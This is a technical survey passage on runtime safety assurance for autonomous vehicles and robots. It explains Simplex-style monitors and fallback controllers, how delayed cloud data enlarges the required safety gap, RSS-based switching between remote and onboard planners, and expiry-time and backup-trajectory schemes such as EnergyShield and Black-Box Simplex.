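To test the design, they trained the rover's network for five million steps and ran the complete system from 10,000 random starting points. The fallback controller had to take over in 456 of these runs. While the fallback controller was driving, the system retrained the network, with a large penalty for every command that the monitor would have rejected. They also tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points, before and after about 71,000 retraining updates. The number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970,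 and the number with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8.

The remaining 8 runs show why the monitor has to stay.

Their second system was a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. Its fallback controller can only turn the pump off, and nothing can take back a dose once the patient has received it, so the monitor has to check each command before it takes effect. They deliberately undertrained the network, and 250 of the first 400 runs led to a switch. The rest of the 10,000 runs had no switches.

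Phan and colleagues also trained networks to balance a pendulum while a filter replaced every unrecoverable command with a safe one, which then served as the training example. When tested without the filter, these networks gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, on average after about 15 of 500 steps. Networks trained with a penalty for their own unrecoverable commands gave none. An operator who trains a cloud policy on data from monitored cars could make the same mistake by recording only what the car did, not what the policy commanded. The cars would still be safe, but they would fall back more often than necessary.

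### Simplex-Drive

The obstacles in these tests stand still. *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents Simplex-Drive, which applies the architecture to lane changes among moving cars. The high-performance controller is a network trained by reinforcement learning. The fallback controller uses *velocity obstacles*. For each nearby vehicle, it computes which velocities of its own car would lead to a collision if both vehicles kept going, and it chooses a velocity that avoids them all. A verified mode manager switches between the two controllers. Chen and colleagues proved the design correct and tested it in simulated dense traffic. They report that it always kept the car safe without sacrificing performance, even when the learned policy strayed from safe states.

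*Runtime assurance of learning based lane changing control* describes a similar design whose decision module is proved correct for collision avoidance. In simulated highway traffic, the design kept the car safe and maintained what the researchers call a considerable level of efficiency.

Other systems have given up more performance for safety. The drone of Desai and colleagues took 10 seconds to fly a course under its unverified controller (which could crash it), 24 seconds under the fallback controller alone, and 14 seconds with the monitor switching between them. The learned path tracker in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* stayed within its limit of 0.9 metres from the path but also lost average speed.

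A fallback controller can have its own fallback. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) puts two Simplex layers around a prototype planner from Mazda. The outer fallback controller only avoids collisions, while the inner one also tries to reach the car's goal. In one simulated run, the inner controller was accelerating to merge when another car braked, violating one of the inner controller's assumptions. The outer controller braked and later returned control. The car then merged behind a different vehicle than planned and reached its stopping place.

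All these designs protect only the requirements that engineers have written into the definition of an admissible state. Tsai and Hariri (2026) demonstrated this in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* with a baseline adapted from Simplex-Drive. They injected faults into a simulated car's high-level commands, directing it to skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or waste its fuel budget. Over 108 runs, the baseline completed 44 percent of missions, the same as a car with no protection, and detected none of the faults. It reacted correctly to the risk of collision, but the faulty commands didn't create any. A monitor that also predicted checkpoints, zones and fuel raised the success rate to 73 percent.

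The theorem fits a requirement to stay out of a restricted zone better than a requirement to reach a checkpoint. Engineers can declare every state inside the zone inadmissible, because a car can stop before entering it. They can't guarantee that the car will reach a checkpoint if the fallback controller only brakes, because braking will never get it there.

### Keeping the trusted part on time

Desai and colleagues flew a simulated drone between random points for 104 hours, covering about 1,500 kilometres. The unverified controllers were in charge more than 96 percent of the time, and the fallback controllers averted 109 potential failures. The drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had switched to the fallback controller, but the operating system did not run it in time for the drone to recover. This delay violated the theorem's timing premise, so the crashes don't contradict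 the theorem. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which runs each task by a fixed deadline, would have prevented them.

Abdi and colleagues point out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the unverified controller. Even a real-time operating system is a complex program that can fail, and if it crashes and stops the monitor or the fallback controller, the guarantee no longer holds.

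**Separate hardware.** Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) introduced the System-Level Simplex Architecture in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*. It removes this dependence by splitting the design between hardware and software, so the safety mechanism can keep working when the operating system or the main processor fails. Tools check a formal description of the architecture and generate circuit designs from it. Bak and colleagues injected faults into both the control software and the operating system of an inverted pendulum, and the system withstood them. They also designed a cardiac pacemaker this way. Bak (2009) describes a case study in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*. He used model checking, a computer search through all the states a design can reach, to verify the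 decision logic before generating the circuit.

The prototype in *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* (2012) switches between processing units within 5 milliseconds, including the time to detect the failure of one unit, activate a fallback function on another and restore its stored values. In the car example, 5 milliseconds would add about 13 centimetres to the required gap.

Abdi and colleagues show how to run Simplex control on a single processor. In every period, the fallback controller runs first and writes its command to the actuator buffer. The unverified controller runs next. The monitor runs last and replaces the buffered command with the unverified controller's command only if the latter is safe. If anything goes wrong after the first step, the safe command is already in the buffer. The same order would suit a cloud-driven car, since a missing message would leave the fallback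 controller's command in place.

If the fallback controller itself fails to finish on time, a hardware timer restarts the whole computer and reloads its software from read-only memory. At worst, the restart comes just before the controller finishes. If the controller has the highest priority and takes a time C, and the restart takes C_r, its command is then ready after

C + C_r + C.

With 2 milliseconds for the controller and an assumed 50 for the restart, the onboard delay ε has to allow for 54 milliseconds. This increases the required gap in the car example from 36.0 to 37.5 metres, and the car can then tolerate an operating system crash. The method is limited because Abdi and colleagues assume that faults occur some time apart and that they stop the trusted programs' output without making them produce wrong commands.

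*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes an arrangement suited to neural networks. A *hypervisor*, a small program that runs directly on the hardware, divides one chip into two virtual machines with their own processor cores and memory. One, the rich machine, runs Linux and the neural network. The other, the safe machine, runs the monitor and the fallback controller and handles the sensors and motors needed for control. The two exchange data only through channels that the hypervisor controls.

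The first experiment used an inverted pendulum, with a decision every 2 milliseconds and a new motor command every 4. The slowest measured times for the trusted steps, from sensing to the switching logic, add up to less than 13 microseconds. The trip to the neural network and back took from 0.3 to 3.98 milliseconds, at worst almost the entire control period. If it had taken longer, the monitor would have found no fresh message and switched.

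In a car with a cloud policy, the radio modem and the network software would belong in the rich machine. The researchers' second test, with a rover in a corridor, resembles this case because only the rich machine had internet access. A simulated attacker used that connection to double the network's speed commands, raising their maximum from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The safe machine slowed the rover whenever it came too close to a wall, and the rover reached the end of the course without a collision. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe machine triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond period.

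Measurements like these don't establish the upper limit that the timing premise requires, because a later sample could exceed the longest of the 10,000. The rover's safe machine also ran a stripped-down Linux instead of a real-time operating system. Both machines share a chip, so the design doesn't cover a failure of the chip itself, whereas System-Level Simplex does cover a processor failure.

The pendulum's monitor also checked only whether the present state was recoverable, without predicting the next one, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The researchers acknowledge that a bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next decision. This never happened in their experiments, and they accepted the risk because time was short and their estimate of the region was very cautious. A car with an accurate estimate would not have that safety margin. If it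 accelerated for one more period from just outside the 33.3-metre mark, it would hit the obstacle at 5.7 m/s even if it then braked fully.

### Where the journey starts

A car parked in a safe place meets the starting premise, since its braking distance is zero and so it is recoverable. Desai and colleagues start every system with the fallback controller in charge. Neural Simplex starts with the network in charge, which is also safe if the starting state is recoverable and the monitor checks the first command.

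Suppose a human driver switches the system on while the car is moving at 20 m/s, 30 metres from the obstacle. Even if the fallback controller brakes at once, the car hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. No later decision could have prevented this, because the car was already outside the recoverable region. The monitor therefore has to treat activation like any other decision and refuse to take over from the driver unless the car will be in the recoverable region when the handover takes effect. The proof stops covering the car after any interruption longer than the onboard delay ε allows for, such as an unexpectedly slow restart of the computer. The monitor then has to confirm that the car is in the recoverable region before it lets another cloud command act.

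## When the monitor relies on old or remote data

The switching guarantee requires the monitor to use current measurements from the car's own sensors, but it does not require current commands. Network delay can make both old, and it is dangerous only when it makes the measurements old.

Suppose the cloud policy sees a fixed obstacle 75 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s and commands the car to hold its speed. The command arrives two seconds later, when the obstacle is 35 metres away. A monitor with current data rejects the command because holding speed safely requires 35.3 metres. The fallback controller brakes, and the car stops 1.7 metres short of the obstacle.

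Now suppose that the monitor's data are two seconds old and the policy keeps commanding the car to hold its speed. When the obstacle is 35 metres away, the data show a gap of 75 metres, so the monitor accepts the command. It would reject the command once the data showed a gap of less than 35.3 metres, but the car hits the obstacle at 20 m/s while the data still show 40 metres.

### How the gap grows with the age of the data

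A monitor that knows the age of its data can allow for it. Data that are A seconds old give the car's speed v and its distance from the obstacle at the time of measurement. At worst, the car has accelerated at its maximum rate a ever since, and it may do so for one more monitor period T if the monitor accepts another command. The fallback controller then starts braking at rate b after a time τ = A + T. Putting this longer τ into the gap formula from the fixed-obstacle example and multiplying out gives

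v²/2b + v(1 + a/b)τ + ½a(1 + a/b)τ².

The first term is the braking distance from the measured speed, which is 33.3 metres in the example. The second term adds 26.7 metres for each second of τ. The car covers 20 of those metres at the measured speed before it brakes, and the other 6.7 are extra braking distance because it is going faster when it starts to brake. The third term grows with the square of τ, so it is the largest when the data are very old.

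| Age of data | Distance covered before braking | Speed when braking starts | Braking distance | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.01 m | 20.2 m/s | 34.00 m | 36.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 12.36 m | 21.2 m/s | 37.45 m | 49.8 m |
| 2 s | 46.41 m | 24.2 m/s | 48.80 m | 95.2 m |
| 10 s | 304.01 m | 40.2 m/s | 134.67 m | 438.7 m |

In the last row the car reaches 145 km/h, which a speed limiter could prevent. With a cap of 25 m/s, the car stops accelerating after 2.5 seconds, and from then on the required gap is 25τ + 45.8 metres. For data ten seconds old, that is 298 metres. The required gap still grows with the age of the data, but only linearly. Even a car that holds 20 m/s covers any gap G in G/20 seconds. If the data can be older than that, the car may already have hit the obstacle when the monitor makes its decision. No finite gap is therefore enough if the delay is unbounded.

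The car can reduce the uncertainty about its own movement by using its wheel sensors to measure how far it has travelled since the gap was measured. If the obstacle certainly can't move, the monitor can subtract that distance from the old gap, and 36.0 metres is then enough again, apart from errors in the wheel measurements. But wheel sensors can't measure how far a pedestrian has walked. Someone walking at 2 m/s may be 20 metres from a position reported ten seconds ago, and someone who has since stepped out from between parked cars isn't in the data at all.

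The formula also gives how old the data can be in a particular situation. At 20 m/s with a measured gap of 60 metres, the limit is about 0.85 seconds. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls the corresponding quantity the *controllability* of a state, the largest delay under which the state still counts as safe. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) compute *shields*, components that correct unsafe actions, for delayed inputs and test them in the CARLA driving simulator. Their shields guarantee safety under worst-case assumptions about the delay, so the designer must be able to specify a worst case.

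### A monitor in the cloud

If the monitor runs on a server, its brake command takes time to reach the car, and that time adds to the age of the data. On a good network the effect can be small. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) compared cloud and onboard braking for an obstacle and found quite similar braking profiles. When network delay rose to between 55 and 65 milliseconds, the cloud version kept adequate margins at lower speeds, but a fast truck braked too late to stay out of the unsafe zone. With delays at the 99th percentile and beyond, cloud braking was unsafe for trucks even at 40 mph.

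*Where to Put Safety?* (Beger, Chen and Hirche, 2026) compares the two placements mathematically, using a *control barrier function* h that is zero or positive in every safe state. At each step, the controller must choose a command that keeps h at or above 1 − γ times its current value. Because the controller must predict the next state, the guarantee holds only if prediction errors stay within a margin Δ. A filter at the plant starts from a current measurement, so it can tolerate disturbances of up to Δ per step.

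A remote controller has to predict even the present state. It starts from an old measurement and simulates the effect of the commands it has sent since. Its tolerance is only

Δ/G − L_u r̄ Δ_u.

G grows with the known part of the delay, and r̄ is the upper limit on the unknown part. L_u is the sensitivity of the next state to the command, and Δ_u is the most that the command can change in one step. If prediction errors neither grow nor shrink on their own and γ is 0.5, five steps of known delay give G = 8.5 for the next step. The remote controller then tolerates less than an eighth of the disturbance that the local filter does, even with no unknown delay. If r̄ is large enough, the expression is negative and the result no longer guarantees anything, even without disturbances.

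Beger and colleagues propose using both a remote controller and a local filter. The local filter looks only one step ahead, so it may react late or get the robot stuck, and the remote controller helps by planning further ahead. The local filter is enough to ensure safety as long as it can find a permissible command.

*NetSimplex* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2013) applies the Simplex architecture to control systems that communicate over a network. Its fallback controller uses linear feedback designed to give a large region of stability, which serves as the recoverable region. According to Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2021), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, NetSimplex handles *bounded* network delay, and its recovery region depends on that delay, just as older data require a larger gap in the table above. NetSimplex therefore doesn't extend the guarantee to networks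 with unbounded delay.

A cloud monitor can't guarantee safety if the car keeps driving until it receives an order to brake. The server could instead give the car permission to drive that expires half a second after the sensors captured the scene, as measured by an onboard timer. This limits the age of the data without assuming a limit on network delay. But safety then depends on the onboard timer and fallback controller, and the server only decides whether the car may continue a little longer.

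### Remote perception and maps

An age limit also helps an onboard monitor that gets the positions of other road users from a server. Suppose the monitor discards positions more than half a second old and switches to the fallback controller when it has nothing newer. If the monitor enforces the 49.8-metre gap from the table, the car can stop before a fixed obstacle without receiving any more data. For people and vehicles, the designer has to add the distance they could move between the measurement and the moment the car stops. That interval is about 4 seconds, in which a pedestrian at 2 m/s walks 8 metres.

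This allowance covers only the objects that the server reported. A person hidden behind a van when the cameras captured the scene may be on the road half a second later. If the next message doesn't arrive, the monitor can detect that person only through an onboard sensor.

Maps raise the same problem over a longer time, since their data may be months old. If a map shows a wall that has since been demolished, the worst outcome is unnecessary braking. But if roadworks have started since the map was made, a monitor that assumes the road is clear because the map shows no obstacle may approve a fatal command. The monitor can therefore use old or remote data as an extra reason to reject a command, but should accept a command only if current onboard measurements also support it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, similarly requires a safety filter to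 have fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) keeps the safety shield and the safe-stop controller on the robot but allows a computationally expensive model that ranks possible actions to run on a nearby server. The robot uses the latest ranking without waiting for a new one. If the ranking passes its age limit or the connection fails, the robot continues without it. The robot may then choose a less useful action, but the shield still applies the same constraints.

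### MUFASA: checking what the server returns

Researchers at Ulm University have tested remote driving functions in simulation and on the road. *A Generic Service-Oriented Function Offloading Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (Dehler and Buchholz, 2026) presents SOFOF, which lets a car switch off its trajectory planner and use one on a server at the edge of the mobile network. If the server's results arrive too late, the car reactivates its own planner. SOFOF checks the timing of the results but not their content.

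Dehler, Schumann and colleagues (2026) add the missing check, MUFASA, in *Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services*. In their system, the server can also take over tracking, which combines individual detections into a list of moving objects. Detection stays onboard because the raw sensor data would be too large to send, so the car keeps some evidence of its own to check the server's results against.

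The checks that MUFASA applies depend on which functions run remotely:

- It matches the server's tracked objects with the car's own detections. The average distance between them must be less than 0.2 metres.
- It compares the planned trajectory with the route and its boundaries on the local map.
- It checks the trajectory for collisions with the tracked objects, assuming that each keeps its present velocity. This check covers the distance the car travels in 1.8 seconds.
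- If it has no reliable tracks, it checks the trajectory against the car's detections, which it treats as stationary.
- Where the object checks are impossible or insufficient, it also checks the trajectory against an onboard grid map of occupied space.

If a check fails, the car stops using the remote services, reactivates its own and waits before trying again.

Objects missing from the server's list are the hardest errors to find. A detection without a matching track could be a real object or sensor noise, and telling them apart would require the tracking that the car has handed over. MUFASA finds missing tracks only indirectly, when the resulting trajectory collides with an onboard detection or an occupied grid cell. Unless the car is following another vehicle, these two checks extend only as far as the emergency braking distance. At 20 m/s and the assumed braking of 8 m/s², that is 25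 metres, with no allowance for the time before the brakes act. The checks also can't predict that a pedestrian beside the road will enter it.

The researchers simulated three attacks on the server. One changed the planner's map, another sent empty lists of objects and the third inserted objects that didn't exist. They ran ten scenarios for each attack. Without MUFASA, the car often left its route or failed to stop behind a vehicle. With MUFASA, it stopped using the remote services before the false data caused a failure. No attack succeeded in four more scenarios with up to 30 other vehicles, where the checks ran 2,448 times and detected 43 problems, 24 of them in the tracks and none in the grid check.

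These attacks corrupted the data without necessarily delaying them, but the results are also relevant to delay. If another car has just appeared, an old list doesn't contain it, so the list is as bad as an empty one for detecting that car. MUFASA can catch the resulting error because the self-driving car still detects objects itself. A self-driving car that leaves all detection to the server has nothing to compare the list with.

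### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The gap formula assumes a stationary obstacle. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) gives the corresponding distance for following another car. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care. RSS is meant to ensure that a car doesn't cause an accident and leaves room for reasonable mistakes by others. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it.

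If the rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f, the safe distance is

v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2b_max,

or zero if this is negative. The *response time* ρ is the time that the rear car may take before it starts braking. During that time, it may accelerate at up to a. Afterwards it brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The last term is the distance that the front car covers while stopping. If the front car is stationary, this term disappears, and the formula is the same as the earlier gap formula with ρ in place of τ.

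When the distance is smaller than this, the situation is *dangerous* under RSS and the rear car must make a *proper response*. It may still accelerate at up to a for ρ seconds, and then it must brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, provided that it responds within ρ and the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. If the car does everything onboard, ρ depends only on its own hardware and software. If braking depends on a reply from a server, ρ includes the network delay, so the safe distance has no upper limit when the delay is unbounded.

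### Safe, guarded and dangerous

Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, use this formula to decide when a car may leave trajectory planning to a server. They measured the response time by making an object appear in front of a simulated car and timing its reaction. In 500 runs, the 99th-percentile response time was 0.319 seconds with the onboard planner and 0.450 seconds with the remote one.

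A car using the remote planner also needs time to switch back to its own. The switch took 95.76 milliseconds on average when the car's planner was loaded but inactive. Keeping that planner on *warm standby*, running at a low frequency with its settings already adjusted for the proper response, reduced the average to 53.69 milliseconds.

These times define three states. Suppose the car and the vehicle in front both travel at 20 m/s, the vehicle in front can brake at 8 m/s², and the other values are the same as in the earlier example.

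| Response time used | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Onboard planner: 0.319 s | 17.0 m |
| Onboard planner plus prepared switch: 0.373 s | 18.5 m |
| Remote planner: 0.450 s | 20.6 m |

At 20.6 metres or more, the situation is *safe*, and the remote planner may drive. Between 18.5 and 20.6 metres it is *guarded*. The remote planner stays in control, but the car prepares its own planner to take over. Below 18.5 metres the situation is dangerous, so the car switches to its own planner and starts the proper response.

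The algorithm makes this comparison for every other vehicle. While the remote planner is active, the algorithm first checks whether the distance is safe given the remote response time. If it isn't, the algorithm checks again using the onboard response time plus the switching time, and the result determines whether the car prepares to switch or switches immediately. If the remote planner is inactive, the algorithm uses only the onboard response time to decide whether the planner may start. In the example, a car 18 metres behind another could therefore start using the remote planner and would have to stop using it at the next check.

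The researchers compared the RSS method with SOFOF and MUFASA by simulating each method ten times in each of six scenarios, four on two-lane roads and two at intersections. In most scenarios, the RSS method allowed less use of the remote planner than MUFASA did, and it allowed much less at intersections than on two-lane roads. It also greatly reduced the time cars spent using the remote planner in dangerous situations. Because RSS provided both the rule and the definition of danger, this result confirms that the method enforces its own rule, but it doesn't measure how many collisions the method prevents.

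They then made eight drives on public roads in Ulm with a dedicated 5G network, while a second vehicle deliberately created dangerous situations. For these drives, the response times were 0.789 seconds onboard and 0.87 seconds remotely, which included time for the sensors and object detection and an extra 0.3 seconds to make critical situations easier to produce. Seven times, the situation went from safe to guarded and back, which avoided an unnecessary switch. Six times it went from guarded to dangerous, so the onboard planner was ready. Four times it went directly from safe to dangerous, so the car had no time to prepare and had to switch to an inactive planner, although the check assumes the shorter switching time of a prepared one.

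### When a response takes longer than assumed

Dehler and colleagues argue that the 99th percentile of response time is enough for their evaluation. At about ten cycles per second, a response exceeds it once every ten seconds on average, but the next cycle starts 0.1 seconds later and its response will very likely be on time.

Even if the next cycle is on time, the car has responded later than the formula allows. In the following example, increasing the onboard response time from 0.319 to 0.419 seconds raises the safe distance by 2.8 metres. The next cycle is also very likely to be on time only if late cycles don't cluster. The researchers mention that dense traffic increases delays, and traffic that is dense in one cycle is still dense a tenth of a second later. If late cycles came in groups of twenty, the same one percent would mean two seconds of late responses every 200 seconds, perhaps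 just when other vehicles are closest. The percentile depends on the five slowest of 500 simulated runs.

Earlier road tests by Dehler and Buchholz show how misleading typical delays can be. Trajectories took an average of 11.94 milliseconds from their creation on the server to their arrival in the car, with a standard deviation of 2.98 milliseconds. In 2 of 15 drives, a delay of more than 50 milliseconds, which would practically never occur if delays were normally distributed, ended the use of the remote planner early, although the passengers noticed nothing.

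The onboard RSS check protects the car against a late reply. The 0.450 seconds only determine when the car starts to prepare its own planner. In these tests the car tracked other vehicles itself, and the check that triggers the switch uses only the onboard response and switching times. If the vehicle in front brakes before the server replies, the car can detect the danger and respond, however late the reply is. Therefore only the onboard times need firm upper limits, but the researchers use a 99th percentile and an average for them. If the car also handed over tracking to the server, as their framework permits, the RSS check would depend on remote data.

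The RSS check is based only on distances to other vehicles, so a late trajectory could pass it and still take the car off the road at a bend. SOFOF's timing limits have to prevent this. The car reactivates its own planner if a trajectory takes more than 50 milliseconds to arrive from the server or if more than 100 milliseconds pass between two trajectories. To detect a lost connection, the car has to run a timer from the last arrival.

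The 50-millisecond limit also starts too late. It counts from when the trajectory is created, so it omits the time the car's data took to reach the server. A trajectory based on old data passes the test if the server sends it promptly. The server stops planning for a car only when the car's last position message is more than two seconds old, by which time a car at 20 m/s has travelled 40 metres. If the server returned the sensor frame's number with each trajectory, the car could measure the data's full age.

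## What the car does while it waits for a command

The car stays safe if the fallback controller takes over whenever a command is missing, but it then brakes for every late reply. To avoid this, the car can hold its last command until an expiry time, follow a backup trajectory that the monitor has already checked, or run a local controller at all times and use the cloud only to improve on it.

### Holding the last command

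Suppose the connection fails when the car is travelling at v = 20 m/s and its own sensors have just measured a gap of 60 metres to a fixed obstacle. The fallback controller brakes at b = 6 m/s², and 0.1 seconds pass between the end of the timer and the start of braking. If the timer runs for E seconds, the car follows its last command for τ = E + 0.1 seconds. With a commanded acceleration a, it stops in time if

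vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2b ≤ 60.

For a car that holds its speed, this becomes 20τ + 33.3 ≤ 60. The longest possible τ is 1.33 seconds, so the expiry time E is 1.23 seconds. For a car that keeps accelerating at 2 m/s², the condition is 26.7τ + 1.33τ² ≤ 26.7. This allows a τ of 0.95 seconds and an expiry time of 0.85 seconds. The same calculation gives the expiry times for other gaps and for gentle braking:

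| Held command | Gap of 40 m | Gap of 60 m | Gap of 120 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 0.15 s | 0.85 s | 2.75 s |
| Hold speed | 0.23 s | 1.23 s | 4.23 s |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 0.41 s | 2.15 s | no limit |

The last entry has no limit because the car comes to rest after 100 metres without any help from the fallback controller.

The safety guarantee fails if the car holds a command without an expiry time. The monitor approved the command for only one period, but with unbounded delay the car may follow it for any length of time. If the command keeps the car at 20 m/s, the car hits the obstacle after 3 seconds.

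A fixed timeout isn't enough either. If a car is 60 metres from the obstacle, a one-second timeout is safe at constant speed but not if the car is accelerating. The accelerating car would start to brake after 1.1 seconds, when it is travelling at 22.2 m/s with 36.8 metres left, and would hit the obstacle at 7.2 m/s. The timeout therefore has to depend on both the car's state and the command it is holding.

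The expiry time also has to change when the surroundings do. If a pedestrian steps onto the road 40 metres ahead, the expiry time for holding speed drops from 1.23 seconds to 0.23 seconds or less. A monitor with working onboard sensors can handle this by rechecking the held command every period as if it had just arrived, since the switching theorem covers repeated commands. A precomputed expiry time is still useful as a limit if the monitor's program stalls, and it lets the car do without new measurements for a short while.

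Waiting for a command is harder for a car moving at 20 m/s than for many robots, because the car can't stand still between batches of actions. In *vla.cpp* (2026), a robot arm executes a batch of 25 actions in 1.25 seconds and then stands still until the next batch arrives. When round-trip delays rose from 111 to 3,653 milliseconds, the arm slowed from 17.7 to 5.0 actions per second.

A robot that holds while it waits for new data needs a rule for ending the wait. *ActFovea* (2026) tests a safeguard for robots whose camera keeps delivering the same old image. Without the part that holds and then stops the robot, the controller carried out another 259 actions on average after the fault became detectable, compared with 2 when that part was included. A version that checked only timestamps held on 97 percent of its queries but never ended in a safe stop.

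### EnergyShield

*EnergyShield* (Odema, Ferlez and colleagues, 2023) calculates expiry times for a car that sends its neural-network computations to a nearby server. The aim is to save energy, because onboard computing can shorten a vehicle's range by up to 15 percent, according to one estimate the paper cites.

As in Beger and colleagues' comparison, a barrier function h must never fall below zero. For a round obstacle zone of radius R, a car at distance r from its centre has

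h = (σ cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ)/R − 1/r.

The angle ξ is 0 when the car points directly away from the obstacle and 180 degrees when it points straight at it. The constant σ, between 0 and 1, depends on the car's geometry and the size of the zone. If σ were 0.4, the car could be as close as R when pointing away from the obstacle but would have to stay at least 1.67R away when pointing at it. The formula doesn't include speed and is valid only below a set maximum speed. A shield checks each steering command against h and, if necessary, replaces it with one that turns the car away from the obstacle.

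To find the expiry time, Odema and colleagues ask how quickly h could fall to zero if the car held its present command. They solve

√2 · L_h · F · t · e^(L_f t) = h

for t. F is the rate at which the car's state is changing now. L_h limits how much h can change for a given change of state, and L_f limits how quickly the rate of change can itself grow. The left side is therefore an upper bound on the fall in h after t seconds. The car rounds t down to a whole number of time steps and subtracts one step because its estimate of the state is one step old. A small lookup table replaces the calculation while the car is driving.

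Each request to the server then goes as follows:

1. The shield corrects the current command using the latest state estimate, and the car looks up how long it may hold the corrected command.
2. The car predicts the server's response time from recent network conditions. If it expects the reply after the expiry time, it runs the networks onboard instead.
3. Otherwise it sends the sensor data and holds the command.
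4. If the reply arrives in time, the car uses it. If not, the car runs its own networks when the time expires.

A bad prediction in the second step wastes energy but can't cause a collision, because the car never waits past the expiry time. The safety theorem therefore needs no limit on the server's delay. It states that the car never enters the obstacle zone, assuming that the obstacle is a fixed disc and the car moves according to a simplified model with one front and one rear wheel. It also assumes that a perception network provides the exact state, a neural network controls the car from the sensor data, and onboard hardware can run both networks within one time step.

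The proof combines two facts. The held command keeps h positive until the expiry time, and the shield can keep h positive from any state where it is already positive.

Odema and colleagues tested the design in CARLA on a 100-metre track with four pedestrians as obstacles, running each setting 35 times. Without the shield, a car that ran everything onboard completed the track in 65.7 percent of runs, and in 22.9 percent when the researchers varied the pedestrians' positions more. With the shield, it completed every run. The shield was therefore correcting a poor driving policy as well as protecting against delay.

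With the shield on, an *eager* version, which sends a new request as soon as it receives a reply, used 24.3 percent less energy than onboard computing. A *uniform* version, which waits until the expiry time before starting again, saved 54.6 percent. It saves more partly because it updates its commands less often. The car made almost no requests within 4 metres of an obstacle. Beyond 20 metres, the eager version saved 33 percent and the uniform version saved 67 percent. In a separate test with 50-millisecond queuing delays at the server, the uniform version saved only about 7 percent.

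These tests satisfied the theorem's main assumptions by design. The pedestrians didn't walk, and the simulator supplied exact positions. On a real road, the wait would be risky because the design allows the car to stop estimating the state until just before the expiry time, and someone could step into the road during that interval.

The shield made long expiry times more frequent, but even these were only 80 to 100 milliseconds, partly because the formula relies on worst-case rates of change. Parsa and colleagues estimate that the largest driving models would need about 145 milliseconds for computation alone. A car with such expiry times would therefore never receive the models' replies in time.

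EnergyShield's fallback also includes the full policy. The car must therefore carry hardware that can run every network in real time, and offloading saves only the energy of running them locally. This doesn't help an operator who put the policy in the cloud because the hardware was too expensive. Since the shield corrects any steering command, the proof would also allow a cheaper design in which a much simpler onboard controller replaces the local copy of the policy. The perception system that supplies the shield would still have to stay onboard.

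*SEO* (Odema, Ferlez and colleagues, 2023) divides perception models into two groups. Those that supply the safety filter run onboard at their full rate. The car may offload the others to a server or switch them off, but it must run their full versions onboard in time to meet a deadline calculated from the current risk. In the CARLA simulator, energy savings reached 89.9 percent and fell as the number of obstacles rose. The filter's information stays current while the car waits, but the car still needs onboard hardware for every model.

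### Backup trajectories and Black-Box Simplex

The car can store a complete plan to follow if commands stop arriving, instead of holding one command and then braking. It executes a new command only if that command comes with a sequence of further commands that leads to a safe condition. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for computer-controlled physical systems.

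At each step, the driving policy proposes one command, and a backup planner extends it into a sequence. The monitor simulates this sequence from the current state. If every resulting state is admissible, the monitor replaces the stored sequence with the new one; otherwise it keeps the old one. The system then executes the first command in the stored sequence and deletes that command. Once only one command remains, the system repeats it indefinitely.

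The monitor therefore has to check that a sequence is *permanently safe*. A sequence is permanently safe if the system stays in admissible states while it executes the commands and then repeats the last one forever, under every disturbance the model allows.

The safety proof is by induction. The system starts with a permanently safe sequence of commands. After it executes the first command, the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from the new state, because the original check covered all later states. The monitor replaces a sequence only with another that has passed the same check. The system therefore always has a permanently safe sequence and never leaves the admissible states.

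The proof does not depend on how the sequences were produced. In the original Simplex design, engineers must verify the fallback controller in advance. Here the backup planner may be a neural network that is sometimes wrong, because the monitor checks each sequence before storing it. A second theorem, about performance, states that the policy stays in control at every step if it never proposes an unrecoverable command, the planner always finds a safe sequence when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

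For the car 60 metres from the obstacle, an acceptable sequence could be to hold 20 m/s for one second and then brake at 6 m/s² to a standstill. If no further message arrives, the car completes this sequence in 53.3 metres and stops 6.7 metres short of the obstacle. The approved second at constant speed plays the same role as an expiry time. A planner can also choose a gentler stop, such as braking at 4 m/s² straight away, which takes 50 metres.

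Both the policy and the backup planner can run on the server, since neither has to be correct or on time. Each message would then contain a command and a backup. The monitor, the sensing it relies on, the stored sequence and the path to the actuators have to be in the car. A server with a detailed map could plan a stop in a lay-by that a simple braking controller would never find, but the monitor would still have to confirm with onboard sensors that the lay-by is free.

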